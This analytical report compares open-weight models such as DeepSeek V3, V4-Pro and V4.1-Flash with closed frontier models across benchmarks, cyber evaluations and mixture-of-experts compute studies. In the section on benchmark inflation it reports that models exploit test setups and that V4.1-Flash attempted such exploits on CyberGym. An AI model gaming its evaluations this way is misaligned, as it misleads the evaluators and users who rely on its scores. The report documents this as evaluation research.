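V3 was strongest in mathematics and self-contained programming problems. Claude did better at fixing real software and at hard science questions, and both closed models scored higher on a test of factual knowledge in English. DeepSeek attributes this gap to using more training tokens on Chinese, and V3 did lead on the Chinese version of the test.

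On these figures, V3 had caught up with the best ordinary chat models of 2024 and was close to the mid-2024 frontier on most of these tests. The frontier had already started to move to models that write out long reasoning before they answer, such as OpenAI's o1 models, which had been available in preview since September. The table leaves out the o1 models, and DeepSeek accordingly limits its claim in mathematics to models that don't reason at length, although it notes that V3 beat o1-preview on MATH-500.

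### What DeepSeek reported for V4 and V4.1

*DeepSeek-V4* estimates that V4-Pro is about 3 to 6 months behind the frontier on reasoning tests. DeepSeek found that V4-Pro did better on these tests than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro and slightly worse than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. People have since quoted the estimate as a lag for the whole model, but DeepSeek made it only for reasoning tests.

V4-Pro's results on reasoning tests vary with difficulty. It earned a rating of 3,206 on programming contests, compared with 3,168 for GPT-5.4. On a university-run mathematics tournament from February 2026, it scored 95.2 per cent, while the three closed models in the comparison scored between 94.7 and 97.7. On Apex, a set of much harder mathematics problems, it scored 38.3, well below GPT-5.4's 54.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 60.9 but above the 34.5 of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

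V4-Flash is a better example for a cap because it took only about a quarter of 10^25 FLOP to train. With a larger allowance of reasoning tokens, it nearly matches V4-Pro in mathematics, scoring 94.8 on the February tournament. DeepSeek considers it comparable to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro at reasoning. It does much worse than V4-Pro on factual questions, scoring 34.1 on SimpleQA-Verified compared with 57.9. It also trails on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line tasks, with 56.9 compared with 67.9.

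In September 2026 DeepSeek made a larger claim for V4.1-Flash, which it trained with about 43 per cent of 10^25 FLOP. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the model already matches closed frontier models on "the vast majority of benchmarks" and can complete over 95 per cent of real-world tasks. The 95 per cent figure is hard to give any weight because it comes without a definition of a real-world task. Readers can check the benchmark claim against DeepSeek's own table.

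| Test | Kind of task | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | V4-Pro | V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line work | 89.1 | 88.8 | 87.9 | 90.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Longer command-line work | 43.3 | 34.4 | 11.8 | 30.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line work that needs expert science | 51.8 | 39.9 | 12.4 | 31.2 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Software engineering | 74.0 | 73.0 | 62.7 | 74.2 |
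| ProgramBench | Writing whole programs | 37.0 | 23.0 | 15.5 | 20.3 |
| AutomationBench | Office workflows | 50.3 | 45.8 | 43.2 | 54.8 |
| ExploitGym | Exploiting software flaws | 22.1 | 33.7 | 5.4 | 15.3 |

DeepSeek lists scores for both V4.1-Flash and Opus 5 on 15 tests, and V4.1-Flash scores higher on five. It scores higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on seven of 16. Even if a deficit of three points or less counts as a match, V4.1-Flash matches or beats Opus 5 on only seven tests and Sol on nine. That is impressive for a model trained with so little compute, but it isn't a vast majority of the tests. DeepSeek's table also omits Claude Fable 5, which entered a leading independent index in first place in June.

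Models with similar scores on an easier test can differ widely on a harder one, as the Terminal-Bench results in DeepSeek's table show. All seven models in the table score between 82.7 and 90.6 on version 2.1, but between 7.0 and 51.8 on version 4.0. V4-Pro is about one point behind Opus 5 on version 2.1 and 39 points behind on version 4.0. V4.1-Flash, which used less than half of V4-Pro's pre-training compute, is 20 points behind Opus 5 on version 4.0. The gap is similar on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, where V4.1-Flash scores 36.8 without tools and Opus 5 scores 56.3.

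### Independent estimates of the gap

CAISI has tested several models trained with under 10^25 FLOP. In September 2025 NIST, the standards institute that CAISI is part of, announced that DeepSeek's models lagged behind the best American ones. Two months later CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning version of Moonshot's Kimi K2 that came out three months after GPT-5. It was almost level with GPT-5 on academic tests, scoring 89.3 to GPT-5's 89.8 on MMLU-Pro and 93.1 to GPT-5's 91.8 on mathematics problems from a Stanford tournament. The gap was wider on tasks where the model had to act in several steps. It solved 40 per cent of the security exercises in Cybench, while GPT-5 solved 73.5 per cent. It scored 56.2 at repairing real software, ten points less than Claude Opus 4, which is older than GPT-5.

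CAISI found the same pattern in V4-Pro in April 2026, this time using two tests whose questions were not public. One was a set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2 that only a few outside parties may have seen. The other was PortBench, a test CAISI built in which the model must rewrite a working command-line program in another language.

| Test | Kind of task | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4-Pro |
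|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| FrontierScience | Harder science problems | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs (private) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
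| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles (mostly private) | 79 | 63 | no result | 46 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Security challenges | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| Estimated ability | All domains | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

V4-Pro beats Opus 4.6 in mathematics and on FrontierScience, but its overall ability estimate is 199 points lower because it scores worse on the last three tests and, to a small extent, on software repair. GPT-5.5's estimate is 460 points above V4-Pro's, which makes its odds of success on a given task about 13 times as high. On a task that V4-Pro completes half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time. CAISI concludes that V4-Pro performs similarly to GPT-5, which was released about eight months earlier. CAISI interprets DeepSeek's own published results as implying a lag of about two months.

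CAISI, an American agency with instructions to assess foreign competition, may not be a neutral judge of a Chinese model. But it committed to its set of tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA score to check that it was running the model properly. Its cost comparison also favoured V4-Pro, which was cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of the seven tests compared.

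Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, combines its results into an Intelligence Index. It revises the index periodically, so scores are comparable only within one version. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models* (2026) reports scores of 52 for V4-Pro, 47 for V4-Flash and 42 for V3.2, DeepSeek's previous model. The company places V4-Flash level with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a closed model below the top of Anthropic's range. Kimi K2.6 led the open models with 54. According to scaling01, short coding problems and agent tasks make up 58 per cent of the index, so it is a better guide to everyday usefulness than to general ability.

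The research group Epoch AI uses item response theory for its Epoch Capabilities Index, with an extra parameter for how sharply each test separates strong models from weak ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports Epoch's average gap between open and closed models as 8 points, or about four months. Those two averages don't have to agree, because a big closed release adds points to the gap without adding months to the lag. The frontier would need to gain 24 points a year to cover 8 points in four months, and scaling01 fits OpenAI's trend at only 14.3 points a year, though Anthropic's at 25.

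Mozilla also estimated how far open models lag behind closed ones using time horizons published by the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Mozilla's fit puts open models 4.4 months behind, which means that closed models handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. If Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 12 hours, an open model of the same date would have a horizon of roughly seven hours. Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction, and its trends are hard to believe if extended very far. In those trends, open models double their horizon every 3.9 months and closed models every 5.5, so open models would catch up in about 11 months. scaling01 finds no such crossing on Epoch's index.

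These averages are only an indirect guide to what 10^25 FLOP can achieve, because they cover open-weight models of any size, and Kimi K3 is the leading open model in Mozilla's comparison. Most of the other strong open models of 2025 and 2026 with published specifications were trained with less than 10^25 FLOP or very near it, so a lag of four to eight months is a reasonable first estimate for them too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives the same range for open models generally, based on other organisations' data.

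### The UK study of cyber tasks

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, a June 2026 model from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. In unpublished tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the institute had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months. The V4-Pro results are more useful here because GLM-5.2 would need its own compute estimate before it could count as a model trained with under 10^25 FLOP.

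The first of the study's two parts used 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. A technically trained novice could attempt the 18 easiest, while the eight hardest call for about ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released five months earlier. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it. The expert level has only eight tasks, however, so a single success moves its score by more than 12 points.

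For the second part, AISI built simulated networks and had the models attack them without help. It published results for one called "The Last Ones", a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take an expert 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released less than seven months earlier. V4-Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier of cyber ability when it was released. V4-Pro's lag on long attacks is therefore greater than the headline range of 4 to 7 months.

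AISI considers the simulated networks weaker evidence than the 70 tasks because there are few of them and because it can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or has lost track of a long plan. The networks also had no defenders. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. It warns that its results don't support conclusions about non-cyber abilities, or about whether open models will reproduce the large jumps it saw in Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

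Other testers report the same weakness over long attacks. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* placed the model's overall cyber ability near that of GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, but GLM-5.2 completed none of its multi-step scenarios. It often got through the early stages and then failed to build on them. Limited training compute may not be the whole cause. Kimi K3, probably trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, also fell far behind the leading American models in a joint British and American test of exploit writing, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

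V4-Pro now has enough separate measurements to show how much its lag depends on the task.

| Tester | Tasks | Nearest closed model | V4-Pro's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Standard reasoning tests | Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | 3 to 6 months |
| DeepSeek | Its own private agent tasks | Slightly below Claude Opus 4.5 | At least 5 months |
| AISI | 70 separate cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
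| AISI | A 32-step network attack | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| CAISI | Sixteen benchmarks in five domains | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

### Do these models do better on benchmarks than in use?

Many people who follow AI suspect that preparation for well-known tests has raised the scores of models like V4-Pro. Test questions may have leaked into the training data, or the developer may have trained heavily on similar problems. Either would make a model look closer to the frontier in evaluations than users find it to be in practice.

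PortBench is the best evidence for this suspicion. V4-Pro is five points behind Opus 4.6 on a public test of software repair but 16 points behind on PortBench, which no developer could have trained on. GLM-5.2 shows the same drop, although Z.ai placed its coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it level with Opus 4.8 on GPQA-Diamond and in mathematics, but it scored 41.7 on PortBench and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7. The mathematics scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplied.

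GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model from OpenAI, falls from 73 on the public software test to 41 on PortBench, nearly the same drop as V4-Pro's, from 74 to 44. If that drop is a sign of training for the test, OpenAI's small model has the same problem. Another explanation is that PortBench requires longer and more exact work, which cheaper models do worse regardless of who makes them. CTF-Archive-Diamond supports this explanation, because V4-Pro scores less than half as much as GPT-5.5 there even though the challenges are public, so secrecy can't explain the gap. The ARC-AGI-2 result is harder to explain this way because the puzzles are short. To separate the explanations properly, a tester would have to give the same model public and private versions of one test.

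Results on new public tests support this suspicion less. V3 led both closed models on LiveCodeBench, whose problems dated from the last few months before V3's release, and on LongBench v2, a test of long documents that was a few weeks old. V4-Pro did almost as well as its rivals in a mathematics tournament held two months before its release. These models seem to lose more ground to the best ones when a test is hard than when it is new.

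V4-Pro was further behind the best models on DeepSeek's private agent tasks than on the public SWE-bench Verified. It beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 and approached Opus 4.5 on the private tasks, but equalled the newer Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified. DeepSeek's private comparisons are informative because the company has no obvious reason to make itself look worse. In another comparison, people judged answers from V4-Pro and Opus 4.6 to 30 office tasks in Chinese without knowing which model had produced each one. V4-Pro won or tied 63 per cent of the time, which is a good result, though the sample was small and the tasks were in its developer's main language.

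V4-Pro scored 1554 on GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis's test of professional work. Among frontier models, DeepSeek lists GPT-5.4 at 1674 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1314. If these ratings follow the usual chess (Elo) scale, GPT-5.4 would beat V4-Pro in about two comparisons out of three. V4-Pro would therefore be a little worse than GPT-5.4 at professional work and clearly better than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Some public scores may also be too high because models can find answers or exploit the test setup instead of solving the problems. When DeepSeek tested V4.1-Flash, it cut off internet access and removed old version histories to keep the model from finding answers. It still saw attempts to exploit the test setup, including on CyberGym, one of the tests where V4.1-Flash beats GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitGym, V4.1-Flash scores less than half as high as Sol.

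This evidence suggests that public tests overstate how close these models are to the best ones by a matter of months. CAISI puts the lag at eight months, longer than DeepSeek's estimate of 3 to 6 months, but that still leaves V4-Pro level with a model that was among the best in the world the previous August.

Closed models may also be further ahead than comparisons of released products show. In July, scaling01 suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their most capable models because of legal uncertainty about releasing them.

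### Wrong answers and long answers

V4-Pro is also less reliable than its benchmark scores might lead a user to expect. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by Artificial Analysis, it scored −10 and V4-Flash scored −23. The score subtracts wrong answers from right ones and doesn't penalise a model for declining to answer. When V4-Pro didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 94 per cent of the time and declined to answer the rest. Those figures imply that it answered about 43 per cent of the questions correctly and 53 per cent incorrectly, and declined about 3 per cent.

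This is a problem of judgement more than of ignorance. V4-Pro scored 57.9 on SimpleQA-Verified, well above Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both scored about 46, but below Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 75.6. V4-Pro may therefore be more likely to answer a factual question correctly than two of the three closed models, but it gives users little warning when its answer is wrong. Ordinary accuracy tests don't detect this fault because they give a wrong answer and an honest refusal the same score.

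These models also write a great deal before they answer. V4-Pro produced 190 million tokens on Artificial Analysis's index and V4-Flash 240 million, which put V4-Pro among the most verbose models the company had tested. V4-Pro's scores depend on this reasoning, and its result on the February mathematics tournament falls from 95.2 to 31.7 when reasoning is switched off. Long answers could also explain part of its weakness in CAISI's tests, which limited each model to a million tokens, weighted by type, on each PortBench task. V4-Pro may have run out of tokens more often than its rivals on tasks it might otherwise have finished.

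V4-Pro's low prices more than make up for the extra tokens. Running the whole index cost $1,071 with V4-Pro and $4,811 with Claude Opus 4.7. In AISI's study, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task at DeepSeek's advertised prices and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, on cyber tasks that both models always solved.

Evidence about long documents is contradictory. DeepSeek tested how well models find several items in a text of a million tokens, and reports 83.5 for V4-Pro and 76.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Mozilla reports 41 per cent for V4-Pro and 89 for Gemini on a task it describes in similar terms. A difference in the tests or in how the models were run could explain the reversal, but until someone identifies the cause, neither ranking is safe to rely on.

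Usage is another kind of evidence. Mozilla reports that in August 2026 DeepSeek overtook Google in weekly requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens there that month were open-weight. Developers in Mozilla's survey complained more about computing costs (27 per cent) than about poor model performance (17 per cent). Mozilla campaigns for open software, and OpenRouter's customers are probably more sensitive to price than most. Their choices show that these models are good enough for a lot of paid work at a low price, but the models could still be well behind on the hardest tasks.

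## What experiments on mixture-of-experts models show

DeepSeek-V3 used an eleventh of Llama 3.1 405B's training compute, mainly because it uses far fewer parameters for each token. Most of the strong models trained with under 10^25 FLOP share V3's mixture-of-experts (MoE) design, so it matters how much performance a developer loses by leaving most parameters unused for each token. Several groups have measured this by comparing MoE models with dense or less sparse MoE models trained under matched conditions.

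### How an MoE layer works

In each layer of a language model, attention lets a token draw on earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token separately. In a dense model, every token goes through the same feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces this network with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token.

DeepSeek gives the details for V3. A token reaches the layer as a list of 7,168 numbers, u. For each of 256 experts, the router holds another list of the same length, e_i. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. The result is the expert's score for that token:

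s_i = sigmoid(u · e_i)

The eight experts with the highest scores process the token, and the other 248 do nothing. The layer divides each of the eight scores by their sum, so that the resulting weights g_i add up to 1. It multiplies each expert's output by its weight and adds up the results. It then adds the original list and the output of a shared expert, which processes every token:

output = u + shared(u) + Σ g_i · expert_i(u)

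The weights also let the router learn. If an expert's output reduced the error, training can raise that expert's score for similar tokens. The shared expert learns what is needed for nearly all text, so the others don't each have to learn it.

V3 has many small, or "fine-grained", experts. With the same parameters and compute, DeepSeek could have built 32 experts, each eight times as large, and used one per token, but the router would have had only 32 options. With 128 experts of twice the size and four in use, it would have had 10.7 million combinations. V3's router chooses eight experts from 256, which gives about 410 trillion combinations, although DeepSeek excludes many by limiting each token to experts on four machines. Elango, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *LatentMoE*, a paper from the chipmaker Nvidia, argue that more combinations make a better model with the same compute.

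### Keeping the experts evenly loaded

Without some correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. Those experts get most of the training, improve, and receive still more tokens, while the rest learn little. An uneven load also wastes hardware. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips, and the other chips have to wait until the busiest one finishes.

Developers usually add a penalty for uneven expert use, called an auxiliary loss, to the training loss. A penalty that is too strong balances the load but makes the model less accurate. DeepSeek instead gives each expert a bias, b_i. The router picks the eight experts with the highest s_i + b_i but calculates their weights from s_i alone. After each batch, DeepSeek lowers the bias of every overloaded expert by 0.001 and raises the bias of every underloaded one by the same amount. With batches of about 63 million tokens,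 an expert with a balanced load processes about 2 million tokens per batch.

DeepSeek compared the bias method with an auxiliary loss on a model with 229 billion parameters trained on 578 billion tokens. The bias method raised the score on a programming test from 40.2 to 46.3 and on school mathematics from 70.7 to 74.5, but lowered it on the multiple-choice test MMLU from 68.3 to 67.2. Text prediction improved by less than one per cent. In smaller models, an auxiliary loss calculated over the whole batch worked as well as the bias method. Balancing over a large batch instead of within each text seems to be the important choice, since it lets experts specialise in, say, code or mathematics. Balancing makes a large MoE model practical, but the gain from the bias method is too small to explain much of the gap with Llama.

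### DeepSeek-V3's parameters, expert by expert

Each expert has three weight matrices, and each matrix connects the token's 7,168 numbers to 2,048 internal units. One expert therefore has 3 × 7,168 × 2,048 parameters, or about 44 million. The first three of V3's 61 layers are dense, and the other 58 have experts.

| Part of DeepSeek-V3 | Parameters held (billion) | Parameters used per token (billion) |
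|---|---|---|
| Routed experts: 256 in each of 58 layers, 8 used | 653.9 | 20.4 |
| Shared experts: 1 in each of 58 layers | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Everything else, by subtraction | 14.5 | 14.0 |
| Whole model | 671 | 37 |

The third row is a check on the calculation. Every token uses nearly all the parameters outside the routed experts, so the two remainders should be nearly equal, and they are. If each expert had two matrices instead of three, the remainders would differ by more than 200 billion parameters.

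Routed experts hold 97 per cent of V3's parameters, and each token uses one in 32 of these experts. Doubling the number of experts would nearly double the size of the model but add almost nothing to its training compute, because the router would still choose eight experts per token. Training compute therefore doesn't limit how many parameters a model can have. Using fewer experts per token would reduce compute less than proportionally, because 14 billion of the 37 billion active parameters are outside the routed experts.

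### Compute savings measured in small models

The most direct comparison with dense models comes from Ant Group, a Chinese technology company that develops its own MoE models. For *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. They measured the compute saving by dividing the FLOP a dense model needs to reach a given loss (average error in predicting the next token) by the FLOP an MoE model needs to reach the same loss.

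The main experiment varied the number of experts from 2 to 256 while keeping the compute per token constant. At every budget from 10^18 to 3×10^20 FLOP, the model with the smallest share of active experts, 0.8 per cent, had the lowest loss. In a separate experiment, making the experts smaller helped up to a point and then hurt. V3's experts are somewhat larger than the best size found in that experiment.

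Tian and colleagues also found that the saving grew with the compute budget. In 2022, Clark and colleagues had concluded that the advantage of MoE models shrinks beyond a certain scale. Tian and colleagues attribute that result to the study's fixed dataset. With the same compute, an MoE model does best with more tokens and fewer active parameters than a dense model. By their formulas, the best token count at 3×10^20 FLOP is about 60 per cent higher for an MoE model, so a fixed dataset leaves large MoE models undertrained. The explanation is plausible, and it matters here because V3 used about 11,000 times as much compute as the largest run in the main experiment.

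They then tested their prediction on a larger pair of models trained on the same trillion tokens. The MoE model, Ling-mini-beta, has 17.5 billion parameters and uses 0.85 billion of them for each token. The dense model has 6.1 billion and uses all of them, so it took about seven times as much compute to train. The MoE model averaged 45.5 across 34 tests, and the dense model averaged 44.0.

The result supports a roughly sevenfold saving, with some reservations. Almost a third of the MoE model's lead comes from one programming test, on which it scored 51.8 to the dense model's 35.4. On BBH, a set of reasoning problems, it scored 35.7 to the dense model's 48.0. The paper is also inconsistent about the loss, since the MoE model's final loss is lower than the dense model's in the introduction but closes to within about 0.01 of it in the account of training. The comparison also covers only one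 pair of models, and Ling-mini-beta used about 5×10^21 FLOP, around 1/640 as much as V3.

The saving appears smaller in an older, less sparse design. Tian and colleagues cite an early DeepSeek model that used 2.8 billion of its 16 billion parameters per token and performed about as well as a dense 7-billion-parameter model, which used 2.5 times as many parameters per token.

Before building Kimi K2, Moonshot ran experiments that compared MoE models with each other, so the results show only the gain from additional sparsity. *Kimi K2* defines sparsity as the total number of experts divided by the number active, which gives V3 a sparsity of 32. Moonshot kept eight experts active, varied the total, and trained models with roughly 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP. It then compared the compute each design needed to reach a loss of 1.5. The last column below shows what Tian and colleagues' fitted formula gives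 for the same designs at 3×10^20 FLOP, assuming experts of V3's proportions.

| Change in sparsity | Compute saving Moonshot measured | Saving by Ant Group's formula |
|---|---|---|
| From 8 to 48 | 1.69 times | 2.0 times |
| From 16 to 48 | 1.39 times | 1.5 times |
| From 32 to 48 | 1.15 times | 1.14 times |

The two groups' results agree closely at high sparsity, although the groups used different data and training methods. At low sparsity, Ant Group's formula predicts a larger benefit from extra experts than Moonshot measured. Moonshot also tested a sparsity of 64, but it chose 48 for K2 because greater sparsity complicates the infrastructure. Going from V3's sparsity to K2's saved about 13 per cent of the compute, so V3 already had most of the benefit.

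A 2025 study of parameters and FLOP by Abnar and colleagues similarly found, according to Tian and colleagues, that larger and sparser models do better when the compute budget is fixed. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, fitted Abnar's formula to new runs at Amazon and also found that as the share of idle parameters rises, the best design has more total parameters, fewer active ones and a lower loss. They add that, in Abnar's results, the best sparsity falls as the compute budget grows if total parameters stay fixed. A developer short of memory would then do better to spend extra compute on a denser model.

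### From small experiments to DeepSeek-V3

None of these studies compared a dense model with an MoE model at anything like V3's scale, so any estimate for V3 depends on extrapolation. Ant Group's formula can be simplified to

saving ≈ (A + 0.016)^(−k)

where A is the share of experts in use, 9/257 or 3.5 per cent for V3. The exponent k depends on the size of the experts and rises with compute. The constant 0.016 makes the benefit level off once very few experts are active. The paper doesn't give the bases of its logarithms, but base 10 for compute and base 2 for expert size reproduce its own prediction of a sevenfold saving. For V3's design, the formula then gives these savings.

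| Training compute | What was trained at that scale | k | Saving for V3's design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×10^20 FLOP | Largest runs in the main experiment | 0.53 | 4.8 times |
| 10^22 FLOP | Close to the Ling-mini-beta test | 0.64 | 6.7 times |
| 3.3×10^24 FLOP | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.83 | 12 times |

More than half of the twelvefold figure in the last row comes from assuming that k keeps rising at the same rate across four further powers of ten. If it does, V3 should perform like a dense model of about 440 billion parameters trained on the same text. Llama 3.1 405B is close to such a model, so sparsity alone would explain V3's performance.

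Amazon's formula fits that assumption badly. Sarkar and colleagues trained MoE models with 0.1 to 2.7 billion active parameters and up to 79 billion in total, and fitted

L = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1−S)^λ + j/((1−S)^δ N^γ G^η) + e

where N is the total number of parameters, D the number of tokens, S the share of parameters left idle and G a measure of how finely the developer divides the experts. The third term is a penalty for sparsity that doesn't shrink as the model grows. With V3's idle share of 94.5 per cent, it adds 0.08 to the loss compared with a dense model of any size. As other sources of error shrink, this fixed penalty matters more, so the advantage of sparsity declines with scale.

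The formula gives just under 7 billion parameters for a dense model that would match Ling-mini-beta. Ant Group's dense model had 6.1 billion, so the two teams' results agree well even though they worked from separate data. The two formulas diverge beyond the scale where there is data. For V3, the same calculation gives a dense equivalent of 170 billion parameters and a compute saving of only 4.6 times.

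Neither extrapolation is safe. Ant Group assumed that sparsity, expert size and other choices act largely independently. Amazon's runs didn't include fully dense models, and Sarkar and colleagues warn that the data determines most of their coefficients only in combination. The fit could therefore attribute too much of the loss to sparsity and too little to size, or the reverse. Such an error would have little effect on predictions for small models but a large one at V3's scale. Training a dense model and an MoE model on the same text with 10^23 FLOP each would help settle which formula is more accurate, but it would be expensive.

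### What sparsity costs in memory and time

An MoE model does less arithmetic per token than a dense model of the same size, but it still needs memory for all its parameters. At one byte each, DeepSeek-V3's parameters take up 671 gigabytes, while those of a dense model with the same compute per token would take up 37. DeepSeek's smallest installation for generating text with V3 has 320 chips, each holding one expert per layer. On 64 of them, that expert is either a shared expert or an extra copy of a heavily used one.

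Each layer also has to send every token to the chips that hold the experts chosen for it, then collect the results. When DeepSeek trained V3, this communication would have added about as much time as the computation took if DeepSeek had not overlapped the two.

The overheads can be larger when a finished model answers users. Elango and colleagues analysed Qwen3-235B, an Alibaba model with 128 experts per layer, on 64 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Unless each expert has about 1,400 tokens to process at once, the chips spend more time loading weights than calculating. Reaching that number requires nearly 23,000 tokens in progress across the system, far more than a service built for fast replies usually has. With enough traffic, communication becomes the bottleneck, which they estimate takes nine times as long as the arithmetic. But their estimate counts only one of each expert's three weight matrices,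 and counting all three lowers the ratio to about three.

For training, the most useful evidence again comes from Sarkar and colleagues at Amazon, who combined their loss formula with a model of hardware speed based on measurements from Nvidia B200 chips. For a budget of 10^22 FLOP, the sparsest design they considered had the lowest predicted loss, but on 512 chips it took 1.7 times as long per FLOP as the least sparse design. Dividing the experts more finely had a similar effect, and the finest division took 2.66 times as long per FLOP as the coarsest.

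A developer who has a fixed number of chips for a fixed time may therefore do better with a less sparse model. In one example, with 32 chips for five days, Sarkar and colleagues found that the best design was less sparse than the most FLOP-efficient one and had a predicted loss 0.031 lower. They report that real training runs with up to 250 billion parameters confirmed this, and that the ranking of designs reversed when they counted hardware time instead of FLOP. The best sparsity depends on the cluster, so the 32-chip result doesn't show that V3 or K2 is too sparse.

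These results mean that a mixture-of-experts design cuts the cost of training by a smaller proportion than it cuts FLOP. If V3's design needed a fifth of a dense model's FLOP but took 1.7 times as long per FLOP, it would need about a third of the dense model's chip-hours. The 10^25 threshold is measured in operations, not hours, so a developer close to it would have a reason to choose a sparser model than its hardware budget alone would favour.

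### Knowledge and total parameters

Idle parameters seem to be most useful for remembering facts. A fact about a minor river matters for very few tokens, so a model can keep it in an expert that it rarely uses. If so, factual recall should depend much more on how many parameters a model has than on how many it uses at once.

DeepSeek compared four base models, running all the tests itself under the same conditions, and the results fit this idea. TriviaQA and NaturalQuestions test recall of facts, while MMLU-Pro and MATH depend more on reasoning.

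| Base model | Total parameters (billion) | Active parameters (billion) | TriviaQA | NaturalQuestions | MMLU-Pro | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 | 72 | 71.9 | 33.2 | 58.3 | 54.4 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 236 | 21 | 80.0 | 38.6 | 51.4 | 43.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 | 405 | 82.7 | 41.5 | 52.8 | 49.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 | 37 | 82.9 | 40.0 | 64.4 | 61.6 |

TriviaQA scores rise with total parameters and show no clear relation to active parameters. NaturalQuestions scores also rise with total parameters, except that Llama and V3 are out of order. The clearest evidence comes from comparing V2 with Qwen. V2 uses less than a third as many parameters per token as Qwen and scores well below it on MMLU-Pro and MATH, yet beats it by eight points on TriviaQA. V3 roughly matches Llama on both recall tests with an eleventh of the active parameters.

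Four models from three developers can't prove the point, because their training data also differed. Alibaba, for example, may have used less encyclopaedic text. The later DeepSeek models show the same tendency, with V4-Flash far behind V4-Pro on factual questions but close to it in mathematics. However, V4-Pro has more active parameters as well as more total parameters. Ant Group trained a matched pair of models on the same data, and the evidence from that pair is weaker. Tian and colleagues report that Ling-mini-beta, with nearly three times the dense model's total parameters, led it by about two points on MMLU and MMLU-Pro but trailed it on two of the other knowledge tests.

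It is also unclear whether sparse models' gains in knowledge come with weaker reasoning. Ling-mini-beta's poor BBH score suggests they might, but the same model beat the dense model on MATH, and V3 beat Llama on BBH by 87.5 to 82.9. Tian and colleagues mention that in Abnar's study, too, MoE and dense models with the same loss performed differently on certain tasks, so a compute saving measured by loss won't apply equally to every ability.

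### How much of the elevenfold gap sparsity explains

V3 and Llama are close to equal at plain text prediction. DeepSeek tested both base models on the Pile, a large and mostly English collection of text. V3 used 0.548 bits to encode each byte and Llama used 0.542, where lower is better. The elevenfold difference in their training compute is therefore roughly a compute ratio at equal loss, which is what the experiments measure, although the two models also differed in data and training methods.

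The table below compares that ratio with the estimates for sparsity alone. The first row uses Moonshot's results, in which each doubling of sparsity cut the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2, and assumes that this rate holds from a dense model to V3's sparsity of 32. The resulting estimate is probably too low, since the first few doublings may save more.

| Basis of the estimate | Saving from sparsity | Left for other causes |
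|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's rate per doubling, extended to a dense model | 2.6 times | 4.2 times |
| Amazon's formula at V3's size | 4.6 times | 2.4 times |
| Ant Group's formula at 3×10^20 FLOP | 4.8 times | 2.3 times |
| Ant Group's formula at 10^22 FLOP | 6.7 times | 1.6 times |
| Ant Group's formula at V3's compute | 12 times | nothing |

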